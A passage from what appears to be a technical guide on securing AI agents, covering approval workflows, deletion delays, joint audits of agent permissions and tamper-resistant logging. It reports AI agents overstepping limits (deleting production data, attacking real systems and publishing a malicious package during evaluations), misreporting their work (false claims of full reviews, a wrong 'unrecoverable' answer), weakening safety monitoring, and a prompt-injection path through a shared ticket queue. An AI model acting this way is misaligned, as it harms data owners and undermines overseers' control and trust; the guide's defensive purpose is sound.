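Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name slows down a hurried person, but an agent can supply it as easily as the volume's ID. A message works only if the agent can't read the inbox that receives it. A safer arrangement has four steps:

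1. The agent requests the deletion. The server stores the exact request and doesn't run it yet.
2. The server works out what the deletion would affect and sends that information to an approver, along with the original ticket.
3. The approver signs in with their own account, on a device the agent can't use, and approves or refuses.
4. The server confirms that the request hasn't changed, runs it once and cancels the approval.

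The description in the second step should come from the server's records, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in an approval screen that shows the recorded action instead of the agent's paraphrase, and the system checks again if the details change after the review. The approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task, so that a malicious employee can't approve their own request.

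Agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions. Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It stops the agent or returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When an approver refuses an action on a resource, such as deleting a volume, the server should also reject any other command from that agent that would have the same effect on that resource.

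### Previews, delays and protected backups

A preview lists the effects of a change before anyone applies it. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows them as a list of differences, so the user can discard individual changes before applying the rest. For a deletion, a useful preview would include the volume's name, its environment, the services that use it, the time of the last write and the date of the newest backup stored elsewhere. Most people would stop if they saw that the volume was in production and had been written to four seconds earlier.

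Delaying deletion leaves time to recover data when everyone has missed the warning. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway has since applied the delay to both. In Abdelwahab's simplified example of the code, a deletion request schedules the deletion for later and marks the volume as pending deletion. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or purge data awaiting deletion.

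A 48-hour delay is rather short, because a volume that an agent deletes at 5 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. PocketOS noticed its loss immediately because its customers' systems stopped working, but months may pass before anyone misses an archive. A sensible delay is longer than the time it would take someone to notice the loss, perhaps a week for a live database and several months for an archive.

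A delay on deleting volumes also does not stop commands that delete records inside a database, like those the agent ran at Replit. Point-in-time restore can undo those deletions by returning the database to its state at a chosen moment. Replit's *Data recovery* page lists seven days of history for production databases on its Core plan. As with a delay, the protection ends when the period ends, and customers still have an outage until somebody restores the data.

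Backups are the last protection, provided that the agent can't delete them. Crane points out that Railway's documentation said "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Backups should be in a separate account, ideally with another provider, where production systems can add new copies but not change or delete old ones. The agent also shouldn't be able to delete the encryption key, because the backups are unusable without it. An engineer can test this by creating a dummy backup and trying to delete it with each of the agent's credentials.

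An infrastructure agent doesn't need permission to delete expired backups. Most backup systems can remove old copies automatically after a fixed period, which avoids relying on an agent to pick the right folder. Teams also need to practice restoring service regularly, because a backup that has never been restored may not work.

### Do people read what they approve?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier report. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. A better test is to show people a dangerous request and see whether they refuse it.

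In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Combining human review with auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode stopped alone.

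Anthropic published these results while promoting auto mode, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer protecting their employer's database would presumably do much better than 13.6%. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. This is another reason for the server to enforce approval.

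People also make poor decisions when they see few prompts, so fatigue can't be the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, and 12 of them allowed the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. They spent 142 seconds on approvals, or about eight seconds per action.

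For a second group, a model approved harmless actions and asked people about only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group's members separately, so the comparison is less reliable, but the result suggests that companies that set every rule to "ask" as a precaution may still approve many unrequested actions.

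### Better prompts take longer

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information improves approval decisions. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so a reviewer can find the problem only if they know the original instruction and how the agent made the file.

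Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
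| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence also saved about five seconds, but the further improvement it brought could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas reviewers at work see unsafe requests much less often and may be less alert.

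Many approval prompts still show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run. The reports don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report the times when it works.

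Companies can also ask people to approve a whole plan before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of the programming agent Devin, which asks users to approve its plan and later to review the finished code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, although part of it is surely due to people rejecting safe plans because they want something else. However, a plan for the PocketOS job would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent decided to do that during the work. Approving a plan protects production only if the server blocks actions outside the plan.

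### A reviewer's working day

The infrastructure agent handles 200 tickets a month, or about ten per working day. Suppose it makes 40 tool calls per ticket, five of which change something, and one ticket in ten involves a change that is hard to undo. The median times for the short description and the consequence statement give the following workload:

| What needs approval | Requests per day | With a short description | With a consequence statement |
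|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 400 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| Every change | 50 | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Changes that are hard to undo | 1 | Under a minute | Under a minute |

The real totals would be higher, because a few difficult requests take much longer than the median and each interruption takes extra time. With five such agents, reviewing every call with a consequence statement would take more than 18 hours a day, so in practice the reviewer would start approving calls without reading them.

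Reviewing every call would also be ineffective. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the agent makes about eight dangerous calls a month. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would approve about seven. A reviewer who gets only one request a day can spend ten minutes looking up the volume and checking that a recent backup exists.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. If agents produce more changes and the number of senior engineers stays the same, each change will get less attention.

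### When to use a person and when to use a fixed rule

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action against rules that always refuse, then against rules that always allow, and sending whatever remains to a person. For the infrastructure agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read disk usage | Allow | It changes nothing and reveals little |
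| Restart a service | Allow up to three times an hour | It is easy to undo, and the limit stops a loop |
| Delete a production volume or a backup | Refuse | Engineers can do this rare job themselves |
| Turn off logging or change its own permissions | Refuse | No ticket should require it |
| Remove a column from a production database | Ask a person | The right answer depends on which programs still use it |
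| Change more than ten servers at once | Ask a person | It may be a routine update or a serious mistake |

A fixed rule is best when the right answer is always the same. Human approval is more useful when the answer depends on facts the rule can't take into account and the harm would be hard to undo, as long as such requests are rare. The approval requirement can also be temporary, as it is for the web shop's agent while it builds up a record of successful restores.

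A second model like the one in auto mode is a reasonable check on changes that are easy to undo but too numerous for a person to review and too varied for a fixed rule. In an earlier test by Anthropic, its checking model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

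That recommendation seems to conflict with the 13.6% result, but it may well be right. Neither Anthropic's testers nor the participants in the other two experiments were experienced engineers reviewing a rare, well-explained change to a system they knew. Such engineers would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

A company can measure this for its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse, and planting incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. If a reviewer approves everything for three months, the planted proposals help show whether the agent's proposals were all sound or the reviewer had stopped reading. The company needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing as many as one in seven.

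If nobody responds to a request, for example at 3 a.m., the server should treat it as refused. The agent can still restart services in the meantime, and if a deletion can't wait, the on-call engineer can carry it out from their own account.

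## Checking servers, data and agents together

A joint check assesses servers, data stores, agents and the links between them together. It looks for access paths, which are chains of links that let an input to an agent affect a server or data store. A company can approve each of its agents' permissions individually and still leave an outsider a path to its customer records. That path may run through two agents, a ticket queue and a server, which usually belong to different teams.

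### What separate checks examine

The infrastructure team normally checks servers for missing patches, services exposed to the internet and settings that differ from the company's standard. Whoever looks after the data records how sensitive each store is, which accounts can read or change it, and whether the backups work. The agents' owners compare each agent's identity, permissions, tools and inputs with its registry entry.

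A company needs separate checks of its servers, data and agents, and a joint check uses their results. Each team's list covers only its own area. At the web shop, the server team knows that the report server logs in to a database, but not what the database holds. The data team knows that the report server can read customer records, and approves this because the server produces a monthly mailing. The agent reviewer knows that an agent may edit scheduled jobs on the report server, which seems like routine maintenance. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the agent can reach the customer records by editing those jobs.

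The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to handle agent security as part of their ordinary cyber security, because agents run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. In practice, someone has to compare the lists of servers, data and agents.

### How harmless permissions combine

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is not enough for agents because it considers each identity's permissions separately. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, or write to a place from which a more powerful agent takes instructions. Parisel therefore proposes "least autonomy", which limits both what an agent can do itself and what it can bring about through the agents it can influence.

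To apply this, a company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the pair meets two conditions. The agents must have a point of contact, either because one writes to a resource that the other reads or because they can communicate directly. (Direct communication counts in both directions, since the reply to a delegated task can carry a prompt injection back.) Their permissions must also span a large enough distance within the company. For actions on two different resources, the distance is

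*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit in the company's organisation tree that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

In Parisel's invented company, a finance agent can make wire transfers and write to a queue of signing authorisations. An engineering agent can read that queue and release manifests, the lists of what goes into a software release. Finance and engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance between the transfers and the manifests is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. This equals the company's chosen threshold, so the pair of agents gets an arrow. Two resources in the same small finance unit, at depth 3, are 1.75 × 1/128 apart, or about 0.014, so a pair of agents whose resources are no farther apart than this gets no arrow.

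The company then follows the arrows and looks for three problems. An agent may be able to approve access for another agent that it influences. An agent may get its own access approved by another agent that it influences. A chain of influence may connect areas that company policy keeps apart, such as test and production.

The argument is convincing, but the distance measure seems less useful. It depends heavily on the organisation chart, because each extra level that two resources share divides the distance by four. If the web shop put all its servers in one IT department, a dangerous pair of agents could fall below a threshold chosen for a different chart. Parisel has also tried the method only on the invented company. A business with a few dozen agents can probably draw every point of contact and judge each path by where it ends.

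*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when that capability requires several things at once. For example, suppose one agent can read an encrypted backup and another can read the key. Neither can read the data alone, but together they can, and a graph that only links pairs of items doesn't show this danger.

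*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills in a public registry, which are add-ons of instructions and code that extend an agent, combine to allow forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues took 651 skills that each passed a check alone and tested all 211,575 possible pairs. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together allowed something forbidden, such as reading files and sending data out. Two models and a human reviewer then examined 200 of the scanner's findings. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 18% of all the findings describe a real risk.

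Permissions do combine in practice, but a tool that only adds them up will raise more than four false alarms for every real one. An agent with a dangerous combination of permissions also may not use it. When Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a dangerous pair installed. A joint check shows only what the agents could do, so the company has to test the models' behaviour separately.

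### Building a joint check

1. **Collect the three inventories.** Export the lists of servers, data stores and agents on the same day, from the live systems where possible. Include the account each server runs under and the accounts on each store's access list.
2. **Match the identities.** One account may be "svc-report" on the server, "reporting_ro" in the database and a long identifier in the cloud console. This is usually the slowest step. Put any account that nobody can match on a list to investigate, because deleting it from the data would hide its links.
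3. **Draw the links.** Draw one wherever data or instructions can pass, for example where an agent reads a queue, changes what a server runs, or queries a store. Mark the links that a server blocks or holds for a person's approval.
4. **Search for forbidden paths.** Start from every text that outsiders can write, and look for routes to the stores that such text must never affect.
5. **Rank the paths.** Put those that end at the most sensitive data first, then the shorter ones. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a tool for authorised security testing that ranks each weakness by the chain it belongs to. Under that approach, a minor misconfiguration on the way to customer records comes before a serious flaw that leads nowhere.
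6. **Assign a fix.** Choose one link to remove, and give the job to a named person with a date.
7. **Check again.** Repeat the work with fresh inventories, because crossing a link off the drawing doesn't remove it from the servers.

### Four agents, ten servers and six data stores

Suppose the web shop now has four agents, ten servers and six data stores. If a combination is one agent using one server to reach one data store, there are 4 × 10 × 6 = 240 combinations. A company with ten times as many of each would have 240,000. These totals leave out chains of several agents, whose number can grow much faster, as *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) points out.

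Most combinations don't exist, because the agent can't use the server or the server can't read the store. The agents' links are as follows:

| Agent | Takes in text from | Servers it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Customers' tickets; the staff queue | Help desk: answer customers, write to the staff queue |
| Checkout | The staff queue; checkout logs | Help desk: read the staff queue. Log server: read. Release server: restore a release, with approval |
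| Infrastructure | The staff queue | Help desk: read the staff queue, post results. Report server: edit scheduled jobs |
| Stock | Item numbers and quantities | Stock server: query orders |

The infrastructure agent can also read disk usage and restart services on all ten servers. The drawing leaves out both permissions because neither passes on data or instructions.

| Server | Data stores it can read |
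|---|---|
| Help desk | Tickets |
| Log server | Logs |
| Checkout server | Orders, customer records |
| Report server | Orders, customer records |
| Stock server | Orders |
| Backup server | Backups |
| Payroll server | Staff records |
| Web, release and build servers | None |

Seven of the 40 possible links between an agent and a server exist, as do nine of the 60 possible links between a server and a store. Together they produce seven of the 240 possible paths from an agent through a server to a store. The support agent can reach tickets, and the checkout agent can reach tickets and logs. The infrastructure agent can reach tickets, orders and customer records, and the stock agent can reach orders.

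The web shop decides that text from outsiders must never affect customer records, staff records or backups. This rule finds violations:

```text
reached = [the customer's ticket]

repeat until nothing new is added:
    for each link that starts at something in reached:
        if no server blocks the link or holds it for approval:
            add the end of the link to reached
    for each item that takes several things to open:
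        if all of those things are in reached:
            add the item to reached

for each data store in reached:
    if outsiders' text must never affect it:
        report the store and the links that led there
```

The second part of the loop covers cases like the encrypted backup and its key. The team runs the rule once for every kind of text that outsiders can write. Starting from the public text in the checkout logs, it reports nothing. Starting from a customer's ticket, it reports one path:

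```text
customer's ticket → support agent → staff queue
  → infrastructure agent → report server → customer records
```

An attacker could exploit a support agent and an infrastructure agent that share a staff ticket queue. The attacker sends a ticket that complains of a billing error and asks the engineers to add the customer table to tonight's report. The support agent summarises the complaint in the staff queue, and the infrastructure agent edits the report job and posts the output on the staff ticket. The support agent reads staff answers when it replies to customers, so it may then send the records to the attacker. No server would block these steps, but the attack requires both models to follow the request, and a recent model often wouldn't.

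Every server, dataset and agent on the path could pass its own separate check. The report server is fully patched and has no internet connection. Only two servers can read the customer records, and the data team has approved both. The support agent reads text from strangers but can use only the help desk. The infrastructure agent takes its work from a queue that is supposed to hold only staff tickets. Neither agent is on the access list for customer records.

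Removing any one of three links would break the path, with different side effects:

| Link removed | Combinations that exist | Combinations a customer's ticket can influence | Forbidden paths | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 1 | Nothing |
| Support agent to staff queue | 7 | 1 | 0 | Staff must pass on customers' problems themselves |
| Infrastructure agent to report server | 5 | 4 | 0 | Engineers must edit report jobs |
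| Report server to customer records | 6 | 5 | 0 | The monthly mailing needs another server |

Cutting the support agent off from the queue would give the most protection, but it would also remove much of the reason for having that agent. If the infrastructure agent rarely edits report jobs, the web shop should probably start by removing that agent's permission to edit them. The shop could later replace the support agent's free-text summaries with a fixed-choice form, which would leave less room for an attacker's instructions.

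After the fix, the team collects the inventories again and should count five combinations. If it still counts seven, the path is still open, possibly because the agent has the same permission through a group.

### When the assumed surroundings are wrong

The drawing is accurate only if the inventories are, and people sometimes record what they intended to build rather than what they built. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious case from exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into fictional companies' machines. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the exercises, had left the connection open. The models got into the real systems of three organisations.

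In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

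In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But in September it added a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. Both diagnoses matter to an organisation deploying agents, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' behaviour led to the harm.

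Some incidents of this kind involve no mismatch between assumed and actual connections, so comparing the two would not reveal them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A company can do this by running a small program inside the agent's environment that tries to contact an outside address the company owns. If the inventory lists "no internet" and the request gets through, the drawing is missing a link. The web shop should test its staff queue the same way, by putting a harmless marked sentence in a customer's ticket and checking whether it reaches the queue.

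### How strong is the case for joining the checks?

No published experiment appears to have compared what joint and separate checks miss on the same systems. The case for joint checks rests mostly on logic. A path that crosses three inventories can't appear in full in any one of them, so a joint check can find paths that separate checks can't. This reasoning doesn't establish how many such paths a company has, or whether finding them is worth the staff time.

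The closest experiment is in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three systems 28 security questions about a live AWS environment. One was their own product, which links identities, servers, data stores and known weaknesses in a graph before anyone asks a question. The other two were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which had read-only access and had to work out the connections while answering.

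Goldberg and colleagues pooled the findings of all three systems and weighted them by importance for security. The product with the graph reported 54.9% of the weighted total, Claude Code 34.0% and Codex 28.1%. The gap was especially wide on questions about how far a break-in could spread, where the product scored 60.0%, Claude Code 27.8% and Codex 28.8%. Claude Code did better on three of the 28 questions, including which secrets more than one identity can read. The product's graph did not yet contain that link.

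These results suggest that joining the data in advance helps. They don't show that joint checks beat separate ones, because all three systems could look at everything. The researchers work for Sola Security, which makes the product. The three systems also used different models, but the product had the cheapest one, so a better model probably doesn't explain its lead. A weakness that all three systems missed doesn't count against any of them.

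Goldberg and colleagues also cite a more direct test of whether knowing how components connect is useful. A model wrote security fixes for Kubernetes with and without a map of the connections between running parts. The map raised the share of correct fixes from 11.1% to 78.0% on problems that depended on those connections, and made no difference on the others.

A company with two agents may need only an afternoon at a whiteboard to check its servers, data and agents together. The case for doing this regularly is much stronger once agents read each other's output, because their owners can no longer list from memory whose text reaches which agent.

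### Using agents as checkers

Joining inventories is tedious, and organisations may want an agent to do it. In guidance on using AI for defence, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes a hypothetical red team, a group that tests its own organisation's security by attacking it. The team gives an AI model data on system architecture, identities and vulnerabilities. The model links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, excessive permissions and a minor software flaw into a route an attacker could use. The centre also tells organisations to verify such results against evidence before acting on them.

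An engineer can verify a reported path fairly easily by testing each link, but verifying a report that no path exists is much harder. Goldberg and colleagues asked Claude Code which roles could read the company's storage buckets, the containers that hold files in AWS. Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and answered that no bucket policies existed. In fact, 65 buckets had policies that granted read access to everyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. The answer disclosed the sample size, but in a separate field below the conclusion.

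This problem may be common. In another experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, leading agents asked to review a set of files failed to read all of them in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agents claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. They missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it first relied on an agent to find test records in which a model might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of records that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

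A joint check should divide the work in much the same way. Ordinary code can list every account and link and run the search, since it won't stop after 40 buckets. An agent can suggest which account names belong together, explain a path to the person who has to fix it, and propose links missing from the code's list. Any report that the check found nothing should include the number of items it covered.

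A checking agent can also accept mistaken reasoning from the agent it is checking. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was a simulation. A checker should therefore rely mainly on recorded actions. It also needs protection from prompt injection, because tickets, account descriptions and file names may contain text from outsiders.

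### The checker as a target

A system that can see every server, data store and agent is valuable to an attacker. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software weaknesses. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfiguration to steal a privileged token.

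Aqua disclosed that theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the public record of the vulnerability, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels for the tool that runs Trivy in automated software builds, so that the labels pointed to malicious code. That code collected cloud keys, SSH keys and other secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

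The European Commission received a compromised version through its normal updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concludes with high confidence that this gave an attacker the key to one of the Commission's AWS accounts. The attacker took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails, from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 clients. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the key was stolen. Hartman (2026), who followed the attackers' campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, called this the highest-profile government breach disclosed in the campaign up to then.

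In a smaller example from the Anthropic incidents, one of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package was a security company's malware scanner, which installs new packages to examine them. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

A joint checker should have permission to read settings and access lists but not the contents of the data. It has to identify which accounts can read the customer records, which it can do without opening them. The usual recommendation of read-only access is sensible and would prevent a compromised checker from deleting anything, but it would still allow the checker to copy 91.7 GB of data.

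Separate credentials reduce the risk further. The web shop could use three small collectors for servers, data stores and agents, each with a credential that works only for its own inventory. They would send their lists to a separate machine that draws the graph and has no login to any of the systems. Nothing else should run alongside the collectors, since the malicious Trivy code stole whatever secrets it could find in the environment where it ran. The company should also block outgoing connections that the collectors don't need, and approve each update by its exact fingerprint, because attackers can point a version label at different code.

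The graph itself remains a risk. Its list of unfixed paths to customer records would save an attacker a lot of work, so the company should restrict who can read it. Separate checks are safer in this respect, because someone who breaks into one learns about only part of the company. The risk seems acceptable if the collectors have narrow permissions, but the benefit doesn't justify giving a vendor an administrator's key to "discover everything".

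### Keeping up with changes

A joint check describes the company as it was when somebody collected the inventories. In the web shop's example, the checkout agent needs an engineer's approval to restore a release, so the rule doesn't follow the link from the release server to the checkout server. Suppose the agent does well and its owner lets it restore releases without approval. A customer's ticket could then lead it to restore a release with a known security flaw, on a server that reads customer records. The new permission creates a second forbidden path, even though nobody has added a server, a data store or an agent.

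Some risks show up only over time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) analyses a large organisation's Azure accounts and reports persistent patterns of escalating permissions that no single snapshot reveals. A company that keeps its earlier graphs can at least see which accounts gain permissions every month and never lose any.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check every night and whenever an agent's permissions, tools or inputs change. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Wang and colleagues' tool checks a new skill against those already installed in less than a millisecond, although collecting fresh inventories takes much longer.

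A nightly check can't stop an attack that happens between runs, so the most dangerous links also need a check when the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues describe a decision that uses two graphs. One records who gave the agent its authority, and the other records where the text behind the request came from. When the infrastructure agent asks to edit a report job, the server would check that the agent has permission and that the request doesn't stem from a customer's ticket.

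The text is hard to trace because the support agent rewrites the customer's complaint in its own words, so a search for the original sentences would find nothing. It is safest to treat everything the support agent writes as text from an outsider, but the server would then also refuse legitimate requests that began with a customer. The web shop could accept those refusals for customer and staff records, and rely on the nightly check for the rest. It still needs the graph to know which links to treat more strictly.

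### Testing the check with planted faults

A clean report may mean that the company is safe or that the check doesn't work. Planted (or "seeded") faults help show which, just as planted proposals test human reviewers. Each planted path should lead to a dummy store of invented customers so that the test doesn't expose anyone's data.

| Planted fault | Step it tests |
|---|---|
| A running agent that is missing from the registry | Collecting the inventories |
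| One account under two different names | Matching identities |
| A shared folder that one agent writes to and another reads | Drawing the links |
| An encrypted file and its key, each within reach of a different agent | Searching for combinations |
| An open connection from an environment listed as closed | Comparing the drawing with the real systems |

Someone other than the person running the check should plant the faults and keep a list with a removal date for each one. They should also plant some harmless lookalikes, such as a path that a server actually blocks. A check that reports the lookalikes too may be reporting almost everything, and engineers will soon ignore it.

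Past incidents make good test cases because nobody designed them to be easy to find. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the checks from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic also learned from this test that a model's reasoning could mislead the monitor that reads it, a problem it might otherwise have missed.

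The results also give a rough estimate of what the check misses. Suppose it finds 24 of 30 planted paths, or 80%, and 12 real ones. If real paths are as easy to find as planted ones, the company has about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real paths, three of them still unknown. The true number is probably higher, since people tend to plant the kinds of faults they already know.

A company can also use planted faults to compare separate checks with a joint check, a comparison that nobody seems to have published. The server, data and agent teams would look for the same 30 faults with their usual checks, and the joint check would get the same number of staff hours. The company would then see which faults only one of the two approaches found.

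## Recording actions, revoking access and recovering

Suppose orders start disappearing from the web shop's database at 2 a.m. The on-call engineer needs to know which agent is deleting them, what it is working on and how to stop it. The database's ordinary log may look the same whether the agent made a mistake, followed an outsider's instructions or had its key stolen. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs a more detailed log, which the company has to set up before the incident.

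### What a log entry needs

Each entry should tie an action to the agent, its task, the person it acted for and the rule that allowed it. When Joe Marsh asks the operations agent to restore a checkout release, the release server might record this:

```json
{
  "time": "5 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC",
  "agent": "checkout-ops-01",
  "run": "run-5e21",
  "started_by": "none",
  "acting_for": "joe.marsh@shop.example",
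  "task": "ticket 4127",
  "credential": "token 9f3c",
  "action": "restore release",
  "resource": "checkout, release 41",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "restore-last-five, version 12",
  "approved_by": "anna.lindqvist@shop.example",
  "result": "completed"
}
```

The release server already has most of this information. It reads the agent's name and Joe's from the token, and gets the decision and the rule from the policy decision point. It doesn't have the number of the ticket the agent is working on. The agent's software could send that number with each request, but a hijacked agent could send the number of any ticket. It is safer for the program that starts the run to register the ticket with the authorization server, which writes the ticket and run numbers into the signed token.

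Some of these fields are easy to leave out. Without the run number, twenty copies of one agent look like a single agent. The "started_by" field names the parent agent when a sub-agent makes the call. The rule needs a version number because it may have changed before an investigator reads the entry. The credential field should hold an identifier and never the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could use a live token.

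The server should also record the requests it refuses, which are often the first sign of trouble. The infrastructure agent makes 40 calls on each of 200 tickets a month. At one kilobyte per entry, a log of those 8,000 calls takes up only 8 megabytes, so there is little reason to record only a sample. Full conversations take more room and may contain customers' details, so the company can store them separately and delete them sooner.

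### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can destroy evidence by accident, for example by clearing old files to free disk space. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a patching agent deletes firewall logs because an employee asks it to. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

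Each server should therefore send its entries, as they occur, to a log store in a separate account. The server needs permission to add entries there but not to change or delete them, and the agent needs no access. An agent with administrator rights on a server can still stop the program that forwards the entries, and the log store will then receive nothing. To catch this, each server can send a short "still running" message every minute, and the log store can raise an alert when the messages stop.

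The log store can also make tampering visible by adding a fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes or removes an entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. An intruder with full control of the store could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the company should copy the latest one to another system every few minutes.

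### Why the agent's explanation is not a record

When people ask an agent what it did and why after an incident, the model produces likely text from the conversation so far, as it does for any other question, so the answer can be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his database could not be recovered, but he then recovered it. An explanation can still be a useful lead, for instance if it mentions a file that nobody had thought to check, but an investigator should confirm it in the servers' logs before acting on it.

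The conversation up to the moment of the action is better evidence, provided that the agent's software recorded it at the time. It shows what the model had read when it requested the tool. Comparing that record with the server's log will often reveal the cause:

| Cause | Agent's software log | Server's log |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tool request that no outsider's text called for | The matching call |
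| Steering | A tool request that follows an outsider's instruction | The matching call |
| Theft | No tool request | A call under the agent's name |

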